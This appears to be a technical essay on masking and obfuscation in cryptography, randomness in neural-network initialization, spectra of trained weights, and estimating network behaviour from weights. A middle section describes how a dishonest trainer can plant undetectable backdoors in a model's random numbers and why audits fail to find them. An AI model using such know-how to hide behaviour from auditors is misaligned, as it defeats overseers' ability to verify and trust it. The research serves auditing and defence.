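If R = [2 3; 1 1], its inverse is [4 3; 1 3], and the published matrices are [3 4; 1 1] and [2 3; 4 3]. The top left entry of their product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 22, which is 2 modulo 5, the same as in the product of the original matrices. The table shows two more choices of R.

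| Secret R | Published M1R | Published R⁻¹M2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2 3; 1 1] | [3 4; 1 1] | [2 3; 4 3] | [2 1; 1 1] |
| [1 2; 3 2] | [4 4; 3 2] | [0 3; 3 1] | [2 1; 1 1] |
| [0 1; 1 3] | [1 4; 1 3] | [3 1; 1 0] | [2 1; 1 1] |

There are 480 invertible 2-by-2 matrices modulo 5. For any one of them, T, exactly one R makes M1R equal to T, namely M1⁻¹T. So if the owner picks R uniformly at random from the 480, M1R is equally likely to be any of them, whatever M1 is. The same is true of R⁻¹M2, so each published matrix is uniformly random on its own.

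Someone who sees both masked matrices learns their product and nothing else. For example, suppose a different program has [2 1; 1 1] as its first matrix and the identity matrix [1 0; 0 1] as its second. Masking it with R = [1 2; 2 0] gives [4 4; 3 2] and [0 3; 3 1], the same matrices as in the second row of the table. Even with unlimited computing power, a reader of those matrices can't tell which program the owner started from.

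Useful programs need more than two matrices and must respond to an input. Zhandry and Chung (2021), in *Notes for Lecture 19*, describe the usual format, a matrix branching program, which is a sequence of steps. Each step reads one input bit and has one matrix for 0 and another for 1. The program runs by multiplying the matrices that the input bits select. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) converts a check for whether a number equals 7 into a machine with ten states, and then into a list of matrices. By Barrington's theorem, a circuit with d layers of gates becomes a sequence of at most 4^d steps with 5-by-5 matrices.

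To mask step i, the owner replaces each of the step's two matrices A with R_{i−1}⁻¹ A R_i. Each R_i cancels with its inverse in the next step. A lemma in *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2023) states that someone who receives only the matrices for one input learns the result for that input and nothing more.

The protection fails when the owner publishes the whole program, because both matrices at a step have the same masks. Multiplying one by the inverse of the other removes R_i and leaves

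R_{i−1}⁻¹ (A_{i,0} A_{i,1}⁻¹) R_{i−1}.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions) as the unmasked A_{i,0} A_{i,1}⁻¹. Zhandry and Chung point out that an attacker can use the eigenvalues to find dummy steps, which an owner inserts to hide the order in which the program reads its input. An attacker can also cheat by using inconsistent values for the same input bit. If steps 1 and 4 read the same bit, the attacker can use the matrix for 0 at one step and the matrix for 1 at the other, and learn something that no honest run would reveal.

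Zhandry and Ma (*Notes for Lecture 12*, 2016) conclude that masking alone gives no security for a complete program. The masked program also needs a layer of encoding that permits only honest multiplications, and cryptographers found attacks on the early candidates for that layer. Jain and colleagues used a different approach.

Reusing a random mask weakens it in neural networks too. Two networks trained from the same seed on different data share W0. If both were trained without weight decay, an analyst who never sees the seed can subtract one set of weights from the other, which removes W0 completely and leaves the difference between the two learned parts.

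### What noise adds

Lattice-based schemes also add small random errors. In learning with errors, an attacker sees a random matrix A and the vector

b = sA + e (mod p),

where s is secret and e is a vector of small errors. Without e, ordinary elimination would recover s. With it, elimination multiplies and adds the errors until they wrap around the modulus and the result looks random. Someone who knows s can subtract sA from b and is left with only the small errors, which rounding removes.

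The modulus is essential because without wraparound the noise averages out. Suppose that s is the single number 7 and the arithmetic is ordinary, so an attacker sees many pairs (a, 7a + e). Fitting a straight line through them gives a slope close to 7, and the error in that slope shrinks as the pairs accumulate.

The trained weights W = W0 + ΔW also combine structure with noise, and they are ordinary numbers that never wrap around, so in that respect they resemble the easy version of the problem. An analyst still may not be able to find the structure, because some patterns in ordinary random matrices are detectable in principle but not by any known efficient method.

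### An obfuscator's randomness and a network's

Kilian's masks hide information because the owner keeps them secret, puts matching masks on neighbouring parts of the program, and makes them cancel when the program runs. Random initialization has none of these properties.

Anyone who knows R can immediately recover M1 from M1R, so the owner must keep R secret. A network's developer can keep the seed used to generate the starting weights W0, and an honest developer has no reason to withhold it from an auditor. The starting weights are therefore secret only from outsiders who receive just the finished network. But knowing the random numbers is less useful for studying a network than for undoing obfuscation. Removing R recovers M1, the program as its author wrote it, while removing W0 leaves only ΔW, because training doesn't start from a readable program.

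The random numbers in a network are also independent of each other. If an obfuscator's random numbers were independent, the program would break. For example, multiplying M1R from the first row of the table by R⁻¹M2 from the second gives [2 3; 3 4], which is wrong. A network can start from independent random numbers because training corrects their effect on the output, and because independent contributions tend to average out across many neurons.

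The starting weights are drawn before the network sees any data, so they can't encode anything about the task. That alone doesn't prevent them from hiding something, since an owner could also draw Kilian's R before writing the program. R starts to hide something when the owner multiplies the program by it, and the starting weights could do something similar only if training combined them with what the network learned.

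To some extent, it does. In the two-layer network described earlier, the learned change in neuron j's incoming weights contains the neuron's random outgoing weight a_j as a factor. If one neuron has an outgoing weight of 1.3 and another has −0.8, the same training example pushes their incoming weights in opposite directions. Someone who looked only at the incoming weights would see changes with random signs. When the network runs, it multiplies each neuron's response by a_j again, so the random signs cancel and the two contributions are proportional to 1.3² = 1.69 and (−0.8)² = 0.64.

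The same thing happens in the feature-learning example with σ removed, where training adds half of v_j to u_j and the output then contains v_j². In both regimes, gradient descent multiplies what it learns by random numbers that partly cancel later. But these random numbers are not secret, because anyone with the weights can read a_j in the next layer, where it stays close to its starting value in the lazy regime, and correct for its sign. In Kilian's scheme, the equivalent would be the owner publishing R alongside the masked matrices.

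Some parts of real networks come even closer to Kilian's format. In the attention layers of a language model, a value matrix and an output matrix are applied in sequence with no nonlinearity between them. Inserting any invertible matrix R and its inverse R⁻¹ between them would leave the network's function unchanged, so their individual entries depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that the seed influences. An analyst can remove the effect of that choice by multiplying the two matrices and studying the product. Between layers separated by ReLU, most choices of R would change the function, so only limited forms of this masking are possible, such as reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors.

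A correctly obfuscated program gives exactly the right output whatever random numbers its owner drew. In a trained network, the initial weights W0 need not cancel in this way. A lazy network's predictions on new inputs, for example, still contain some of its starting output f0.

### Starting weights that cancel by design

Researchers sometimes do choose starting weights that cancel. They pair each hidden neuron with another that has the same incoming weights and the negated outgoing weight. The two contributions, a_j σ(w_j·x) and −a_j σ(w_j·x), sum to zero, so the network outputs zero on every input before training. This is the nearest counterpart to Kilian's masks in ordinary practice, since the random numbers are correlated across parts of the network and cancel when it runs.

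The pairing makes the starting weights easier to remove. Training pushes the incoming weights of the two twins in opposite directions, because their outgoing weights have opposite signs. If an incoming weight starts at 0.80 in both twins and training moves it by 0.03, one twin ends at 0.83 and the other at 0.77. The average of the two is the starting weight, 0.80, and half their difference is the learned part, 0.03. An analyst who knows about the pairing can therefore recover W0 and ΔW without the seed.

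The calculation is accurate in the lazy regime, where the two movements are almost exactly equal and opposite. In a feature-learning network, the twins can start responding to different inputs, and their average then moves away from the starting weight. In both cases the correlation hides nothing, because anyone can see it in the starting weights and usually in the trained ones too. Correlated starting weights could conceal something only if the correlation were undetectable.

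### Honest and chosen randomness

A dishonest trainer can create such a correlation. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer could plant an undetectable trapdoor through the random numbers. They proved this for certain random-feature models, under stated hardness assumptions. In these models the first layer stays random and training fits only the output layer, so they are an extreme case of networks that compute with their initialization.

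One of those assumptions concerns lattices, but the attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 doesn't affect it, because the attack exploits the special structure of module lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident even in its own post-quantum standards, several of which use module lattices.

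The theorem's trapdoor exists because someone planted it and kept the key, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training hides things in its random numbers. For randomness that no one has tampered with, the relevant evidence is the result by Bogdanov and colleagues about unusual input pairs that exist without anyone planting them.

The theorem does limit what an auditor can establish about an honest model of this kind. If an efficient procedure examined the weights and certified most honest models as free of trapdoors, it would also certify most of the tampered ones. Otherwise it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. An honest developer therefore can't use the weights to prove that a model is clean. The developer can't use the random numbers either, because they could pass every efficient test without being random.

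The remedy is to control where the random numbers come from. Besides having the client supply them, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it sampled them correctly, or having several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. The client also needs proof that the trainer used those numbers and followed the training algorithm, and producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. These methods suit a client who has specified the algorithm and is only renting computing power. They are much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training.

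A short seed also offers some protection. A trainer who must generate all the starting weights from a 32-bit seed with standard software can't set individual weights freely and has about 4.3 billion sets to choose from. They could still try many seeds and keep the one that best suits their purpose, unless someone else picks the seed.

The trapdoors described so far are hidden in random numbers that training leaves unchanged. A client who distrusts a model might train it a little further to try to disrupt anything hidden in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can fail for a different kind of trapdoor, which a trainer adds to a finished model. They left open whether trapdoors in the random numbers can also be made to survive further gradient descent.

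## Random matrix theory and measured spectra: finding the learned part of a weight matrix

People who study a published network usually have only the trained weights W, not the seed, so they can't subtract the initial weights W0. They have to look for the learned part in each matrix as a whole, using the fact that large matrices of independent random numbers stretch vectors by predictable amounts.

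Singular values measure this stretching. Every matrix is a sum of the form

W = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …,

in which the u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the v's. The matrix turns an input along v_1 into an output along u_1 that is s_1 times as long. The numbers s_1, s_2 and so on, in decreasing order, are the singular values, and the whole list is the matrix's spectrum. The u's and v's are the singular vectors. Each term of the sum is a rank-one matrix, an outer product like the gradient for a single training example.

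### The band that noise produces

Take a square matrix of n rows and n columns whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. As n grows, its singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2 with density

(1/π) √(4 − s²),

and the largest one settles at 2. This is the square case of a law that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967. The law hardly depends on how the entries are distributed, as long as they have the right variance.

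For a matrix with p rows and q columns whose entries have standard deviation σ, the band runs from σ|√p − √q| to σ(√p + √q). The first layer of the earlier example network has 10,000 rows, 100 columns and a standard deviation of 1, so before training its 100 singular values all lie between about 90 and 110. This holds for practically every seed, so an analyst can use the band without knowing the seed.

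### When an added pattern becomes visible

Suppose that training adds a single rank-one pattern of strength θ to the square matrix, so that

W = W0 + θ u vᵀ,

where u and v have length 1 and have nothing to do with W0. With n = 10,000 and θ = 2, the added entries are about 0.0002 in size and the random ones about 0.01. Nobody could see the pattern by reading entries. But W turns the vector v into 2u + W0v, and W0v has a length of about 1 and a random direction, so the result has a length of about √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24. Noise alone stretches no vector by more than about 2.

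The vector that W stretches most is not quite v. It tilts towards directions that the noise also happens to stretch, and this raises the largest singular value to 2.5. In general, as Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, a pattern of low rank moves the extreme singular values of a large random matrix only if its strength exceeds a threshold, which depends on the spectrum of the noise. In the square case the threshold comes from the function

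G(s) = average of s/(s² − ν²) over the noise's singular values ν = [s − √(s² − 4)] / 2.

An isolated singular value appears at the point s beyond the band where G(s) = 1/θ. G equals 1 at the band's edge, s = 2, and falls towards 0 as s grows, so the equation has a solution only if θ is greater than 1. That solution is s = θ + 1/θ. The squared overlap between v and the corresponding singular vector, which ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), is 1 − 1/θ².

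| Strength θ of the pattern | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (band edge) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

The isolated value is called a spike, and the band is called the bulk. Below a strength of 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 and its singular vector is no closer to v than a random vector. The change at this threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

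Above the threshold, an analyst can also invert the formula to calculate a pattern's strength from its singular value. If the band ends at 2, a singular value of 2.5 implies a pattern of strength 2. The pattern's direction stays uncertain because the starting weights have tilted the singular vector away from it.

### What one gradient step adds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the first step of gradient descent on a two-layer network adds almost exactly one rank-one pattern to the incoming weights, although the change could in principle have been much messier. Their network has N neurons and d inputs and trains on n examples, with all three numbers growing in proportion. They hold the outgoing weights a_j fixed during this step.

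The starting outputs are close to zero, so the errors are roughly the targets y_i themselves. The step for neuron j is then proportional to

a_j × average over examples of y_i σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i.

The slope σ′ varies across neurons and examples. Replacing each slope by the average slope leaves a_j times the average of y_i x_i. That average of y_i x_i is the same for every neuron, so the whole update becomes a rank-one matrix. The variations in the slope add a remainder that is spread over many directions. Ba and colleagues proved that the remainder's spectral norm is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithms.

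The average of the inputs weighted by their targets points roughly in the direction in which the target function rises. With a large enough learning rate, the updated matrix therefore has the bulk of W0 plus one spike whose singular vector is aligned with the target. The bulk is pure initialization, since the step leaves the other singular values unchanged.

The alignment is imperfect because of the tilt in the table above and because n examples give only an estimate of the target's direction. With a linear target and four examples per input dimension, Ba and colleagues' formula multiplies the squared overlap by 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. In a square matrix, a spike of strength 2 then has a squared overlap of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 with the true direction. If the target has hardly any linear part, the average of y_i x_i is mostly sampling noise, but the formula still gives a spike when the step is large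 enough. So a spike is good evidence that training changed the matrix, but the change may be useless.

### Larger steps, more steps and more realistic data

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, showed that one very large step on a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d teaches the first layer at most one direction. Learning several directions in one step takes at least about d² examples. For some targets, the network can learn more directions by taking several steps, each on fresh examples. With the target z_1 + z_1z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are two of the inputs, the network learns z_1 in the first step. It can then learn z_2 in a later step, because z_1z_2 is linear in z_2 for any given z_1. With the target z_1 + z_2z_3, the network learns only z_1 in any number of steps that stays fixed as d grows.

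Very large steps also change the bulk. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) modelled the network after such a step as a random matrix plus one spike, and found that the random matrix has a larger variance than W0. The extra variance comes from variations in slope that were negligible for smaller steps, and is inversely proportional to the number of examples per input dimension. The paper's calculation of the network's error relied on a non-rigorous method from physics. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) supplied a proof for the case where the number of examples grows slightly faster than d. In that case the extra noise vanishes, leaving W0 plus the spike. With fewer examples, the noise that training adds is stronger in some directions than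 in others. So even after one step, part of the bulk can come from training and have some structure.

All of these results assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which real data do not. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) allowed uneven variation and one dominant direction in the data. They found that the gradient is often close to a matrix of rank two, with one part that depends on the network's remaining errors and another aligned with the dominant direction of the inputs. A spike may therefore reflect a property of the data that has little to do with the task, such as overall brightness in photographs. The gradients are nearly low-rank under both the lazy and feature-learning scalings, so a lazy ΔW also has structure but is hard to see because it is small.

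The threshold formula also assumes that the pattern is independent of the noise. Gradient descent violates this assumption because the signals that determine each update pass through the starting weights. In an extreme case, an update of strength 0.5 could line up with the top singular vectors of W0 and raise the largest singular value from 2 to 2.5. An analyst using the formula would then infer a strength of 2, although the true strength is below the threshold.

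Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, developed a theory that accounts for this dependence. It describes how the spikes evolve over any fixed number of steps, in networks of any depth, in the limit of infinite width. In image networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a few singular values left the band over thousands of steps while the band stayed in place, as the theory predicts. Networks with 256 channels behaved much like networks with 2,048.

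This pattern did not hold on larger tasks. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the whole bulk shifted and grew a tail. GPT-type language models trained on 4 billion tokens changed even more. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the large number of outputs causes this. A model that chooses among about 50,000 tokens receives errors in far more directions than its width, which might be 768, so the learned part fills the matrix instead of forming a few spikes. Their theory of this case covers only a single step of a linear network. An analyst who treated everything inside the band as leftover initialization in a language model would probably discard much of what the model had learned.

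In other cases the noise fades while the pattern grows. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solved a linear network that learns a rank-one matrix of strength 1 from inputs that vary equally in every direction. Each step multiplies the current weights by 1 − ε, where ε is the learning rate, and adds ε times the target matrix. For an n × n matrix whose entries start with variance 1/n, the spike leaves the band once the random part has shrunk to half its starting size, which takes seven steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With further training, the starting weights shrink toward zero.

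Park and colleagues also studied training on small random batches, where the spread of the weights late in training depends on the noise in the batches and the shape of the loss. Training can therefore produce a random-looking bulk after the one from initialization has gone.

The exact theory covers very little of a real training run. Ba and colleagues analyse the spike after one training step, and most extensions cover either one step or a number of steps that stays fixed as network size goes to infinity. One of the language models whose spectra appear below was trained for 143,000 steps.

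### The threshold in the two regimes

For a matrix with p rows, q columns and entries of standard deviation σ, the threshold is σ(pq)^(1/4). In the first layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, where σ = 1, the threshold is about 32. The lazy ΔW in that layer has a norm of about 1 and would have to be about thirty times larger to produce a spike, so the trained layer's spectrum is practically the same as the untrained layer's.

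The feature-learning ΔW in the same layer has a Frobenius norm of about 100. If all of it lay in one direction, the trained matrix would have a singular value of about 142, well above the band's edge at 110. The corresponding singular vectors would match the learned input direction with a squared overlap of 0.98, but would match the list of how strongly each neuron responds to it with a squared overlap of only about 0.5, because that list has 10,000 numbers to estimate and the input direction has only 100.

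The same ΔW could also be invisible. If it is spread evenly over k directions, its strength in each is 100/√k, which falls below the threshold of 32 once k exceeds ten. In the matrices between wide layers, the feature-learning ΔW has a spectral norm of about 1 under the rough scalings, and the threshold there is also 1. Whether feature learning produces a visible spike then depends on constants that those scalings leave out, such as the learning rate and the length of training.

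Running a lazy network on its training inputs still distinguishes it from an untrained one. Suppose it has learned 500 labels chosen by coin toss. An untrained network would get all 500 right with probability 2^−500, or about 1 in 10^150. The spectrum does not show this difference because it ignores the data and describes one layer at a time. However, running the network shows little about how the weights produce the labels it has learned.

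### Patterns that no known efficient method finds

Some patterns below the threshold are detectable in principle, but the search would take far too long. The best-known example is the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest clique, a group in which everyone is friends with everyone else, will have about 20 members. If 40 people are then chosen at random and all made friends with each other, they form a clique so unlikely to arise by chance that anyone who found it would know somebody had planted it.

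The clique is hard to find. There are about 10^112 groups of 40 people, and although cleverer searches need far fewer checks, no known efficient method works when the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. The same threshold appears in the spectrum. In a table with 1 for friends and −1 for everyone else, the noise band ends at about 200, and a rank-one pattern needs a strength above 100 to produce an eigenvalue outside it. The clique's pattern has a strength of only 40.

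Sparse principal component analysis is closer to the problem of reading weights. It looks for a pattern in noisy data, assuming that the pattern involves only a small share of the variables. For example, an n × n matrix with n = 1,000,000 and noise of variance 1/n might contain a rank-one pattern of strength 0.8 that occupies 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, with random signs. The pattern is too weak to see in the spectrum, where the detection threshold is 1, or in individual entries, where each added value is only 8% of the noise's standard deviation.

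A search through every choice of rows, columns and signs would still find the pattern. For the right choice, the sum of the sign-corrected entries is 800 standard deviations above zero, while the largest such sum in a matrix of pure noise is only about 500. But no known efficient method can find a pattern this weak when it occupies many more than √n rows (here, √n is 1,000). Researchers call this a gap between statistical and computational detection.

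This is the most natural way for random initialization to hide a learned pattern without an adversary. When an input aligns with a pattern of strength 0.8, the learned part produces a response 0.8 times as large as that of the starting weights, so later layers could make good use of it.

But the difficulty applies to someone who has only the weights. Gradient descent is efficient, and it found the pattern by using data. In the setting Ba and colleagues studied, the learned direction is roughly the average of the inputs weighted by their targets, which anyone with the training data can compute without looking at the network. The gap matters more when the relevant inputs are missing, for example if a few unusual training examples taught the network a behaviour that nobody thinks to test.

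### Spectra of trained image networks

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested how closely trained weights resemble random ones. Besides the shape of the band, they checked the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which follow a known distribution in random matrices, and the entries of the singular vectors, which should follow a bell curve. They examined small networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 and large published image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG19. In most of these matrices, the bulk of the singular values and vectors were consistent with randomness, and only the vectors of the largest singular values clearly deviated from it.

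They then trained one small network in different regimes by changing the scale of its output, a method that Chizat and colleagues introduced. The table gives the results for the weights of the second hidden layer.

| Regime | Accuracy on test images | Singular values | Singular vectors that look non-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature learning | 52.7% | band plus many large values | those of the largest and smallest values |
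| intermediate | 55.2% | band plus some large values | those of the largest values |
| lazy | 50.4% | almost unchanged from the start | none |

The lazy layer behaves as the threshold predicts. It had still learned something, since restoring its initial weights lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. When Thamm and colleagues subtracted W0, the lazy layer's ΔW had large singular values with non-random vectors, as the whole matrix did in the intermediate regime. In this network, then, the initialization masked the learned part in spectral tests, and the seed, which reproduces W0, was enough to reveal it.

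The lazy ΔW also had a random-looking bulk. This bulk must have come from training, because the subtraction had removed the starting weights. The starting weights may still have shaped it, for instance by affecting which neurons responded to which images.

Passing a randomness test is weak evidence that a matrix contains no information. The distribution of gaps matched the prediction for random matrices in all three regimes, including the one with the most feature learning, so that test can't distinguish the regimes. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a network learns to imitate another network with random weights by copying those weights exactly. All of its weights are then learned, but they still pass every randomness test.

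### Deleting the bulk

A more direct test is to delete part of the spectrum and see whether the network still works. Setting a singular value to zero removes one term from the sum that makes up the matrix. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) did this to image classifiers, starting from the smallest singular values. In one convolutional layer of a small network, they could delete about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. In this network, AlexNet and VGG19, deletion also did little harm to accuracy on new images until it reached the largest singular values.

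This result favours the noise hypothesis, at least for these networks. It doesn't establish where the noise came from, because the experiment did not compare the bulk with W0. The closest evidence comes from the fully connected networks that Thamm and colleagues trained without weight decay. The bulk in those networks kept nearly its starting scale, so most of it was probably initialization.

The outcome was different when Staats and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, which forced the networks to memorize wrong answers. With all labels shuffled, training accuracy fell once they deleted more than 30% of the singular values in the same convolutional layer. The memorized labels were mostly in the middle of the spectrum, where the singular vectors looked random, so information the network had learned could be mistaken for noise. That information was useless for new images,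 so deleting it could help. In networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%.

They improved on this by also shrinking the largest values, since noise inflates them. In the square example, the correction would turn 2.5 back into 2. With both changes, test accuracy rose by up to 6%. But the method needs a fairly clear boundary between structure and noise. When they trained networks for much longer than necessary, filtering no longer helped, and accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. They concluded that information and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum.

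In lazy networks, accuracy depends on the spectral bulk. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes. Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values in the weight matrices of the three hidden layers significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy but had a negligible effect on the feature-learning network.

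In a related experiment, they froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest, which gave 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when every layer was trained. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. The bulk in the frozen layers certainly came from initialization, and the network needed it because the later layers had learned to use those particular random features. Deleting the noise is therefore a good way to simplify some feature-learning networks, but it breaks a network that computes with its initialization.

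### Transformers

The same paper examined the transformer language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). The matrices differed greatly within each model. The query matrices, which help determine which tokens the model attends to, had many singular values above the band, while the attention-output matrices, which pass on the results of attention, stayed close to the random prediction.

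Staats and colleagues checked whether the singular values outside the band reflected learning by comparing their singular vectors with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. Vectors outside the band often aligned closely with these directions, while those inside it aligned much less. The researchers then deleted a tenth of the spectrum at a time from all Pythia matrices of a given type. Removing the tenth with the largest singular values did the most damage, and the attention-output matrices were the least sensitive overall.

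However, the smallest singular values were not always noise. In the matrices that expand and compress each layer's activity, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. The shape of these matrices explains how this can happen. A random matrix with four times as many rows as columns has its band between σ√q and 3σ√q, where q is the number of columns, so none of its singular values starts near zero. Training can push one below the band, making the layer respond less to some direction in its input. Looking only for large spikes would miss this learned structure.

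Experiments on compressing language models had given conflicting results about these small values. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra proposed layer-selective rank reduction, which deletes the small singular values of chosen weight matrices, and found that it improved a model's performance on some tasks. Another team had found that small values were essential.

Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Deleting BERT's smallest singular values before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced its accuracy sharply. So the small values in the fine-tuned model contained something learned during fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues warn that compressing a model this way could remove safety behaviour that developers had added through fine-tuning, though they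 did not test this.

These deletions don't show whether the remaining bulk of a language model is its original initialization. Staats and colleagues had to fit the width of the band to each trained matrix because regularization had changed the scale of the weights. In one Pythia layer, the attention-output matrix was aligned with its inputs after 1,000 steps but had lost that alignment by the end of training, so its final random appearance doesn't show that training left it unchanged. The singular values of that matrix also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that it shares with the value matrix. Determining whether such a matrix still contains its initial random values requires comparing it with its starting weights.

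## Estimates and proofs computed from the weights

A matrix's spectrum can show that training changed the matrix, but not how the network behaves. An analyst can try to calculate the behaviour from all the weights together, either by estimating it, assuming the unexplained parts are independent, or by proving a bound that holds for any noise.

ARC gives a small example of presumed independence. A circuit takes three random bits and computes (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so if the brackets were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because all three bits must be 1. An analyst who notices that both brackets use x2 can correct the estimate. A proof that uses only the two probabilities of 1/4 can show only that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4.

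### Estimating averages in a random network

Wu and colleagues presume independence in a similar way to estimate a random network's average output. They call their method cumulant propagation. Their networks have n neurons in every layer, ReLU between layers, and weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The inputs are standard normal random numbers.

The calculation starts from a single neuron. Suppose the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Half the time the input is negative and the output is 0. The other half of the time the output averages 0.798σ, so the overall average is 0.399σ. If the input has mean μ instead of 0, the average output is

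μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

In the first layer, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is exactly normal. Its variance is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is about 2. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.41, and the average output is about 0.56.

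A second-layer neuron multiplies these averages by its own weights and adds the results. Because the weights have random signs, the sum is about 0.8 in magnitude, positive for some neurons and negative for others. The standard deviation at this layer is about 1.17, so the formula gives an average output of about 0.97 for a neuron whose sum is 0.8 and about 0.17 for one whose sum is −0.8. The method captures these differences between neurons because it uses the actual random weights, whereas averaging over seeds would give 0 for every sum.

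Each input to the second layer is a sum of many small contributions, so in a wide network it is close to normal. Repeating the two steps layer by layer gives an estimate for the output. This simplest version tracks the means and one overall variance per layer.

It treats the neurons in a layer as independent, although they share inputs. The next version also tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons. The effect of a layer of weights on these covariances can be computed exactly. A ReLU multiplies each covariance by roughly the product of the fractions of inputs on which each neuron is active, so two neurons that are each active half the time keep about a quarter of their covariance. The covariances affect the final averages because they change the variance of the next layer's inputs, by roughly 6% at width 256.

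Covariances still miss some dependence. Let a and b be independent coin tosses worth 1 or −1, and let c = ab. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are 0, but the product abc is always 1. The third-order cumulant captures this dependence. Cumulants are summary statistics that start with means and covariances and extend to relationships among three or more variables. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0. In a wide random network, the higher cumulants are small and generally shrink as the order rises. Wu and colleagues found that tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K.

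This works only if the algorithm computes cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately, and more accurately than the rest. The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network widens, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues left out this separate computation and a related correction, the error no longer fell with width.

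### How it compares with sampling

The usual way to find an average is to run the network on many random inputs. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε² operations in total, so it is faster by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial nonlinearities and a fixed number of layers, when the target mean squared error is no larger than about 1/n².

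They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimized code often took longer to run than sampling.

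Cumulant propagation has an even larger advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The same amount of computation would allow 5,695 sampling runs. If the true probability is 1 in 570,000, almost certainly none of those runs will exceed 3, but cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% at probabilities that low. It remained better than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling could detect.

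Third-order cumulants explain much of this advantage. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Giving it a third cumulant of 0.3 raises that probability to about 0.0031 but leaves the average output of a ReLU almost unchanged, so ignoring the third cumulant causes a much larger relative error in the rare event's probability than in the average.

True randomness in a wide network's weights therefore does not by itself prevent an analyst from using them to work out the network's average behaviour. This supports the noise hypothesis for untrained networks, but only for averages and for events that are not too rare, so it does not cover the hidden input pairs that Bogdanov and colleagues described.

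ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Under its matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation of their structure, and does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and need not be understandable to people. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC gives the network a second input, chosen at random and independently of the explanation, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over that input.

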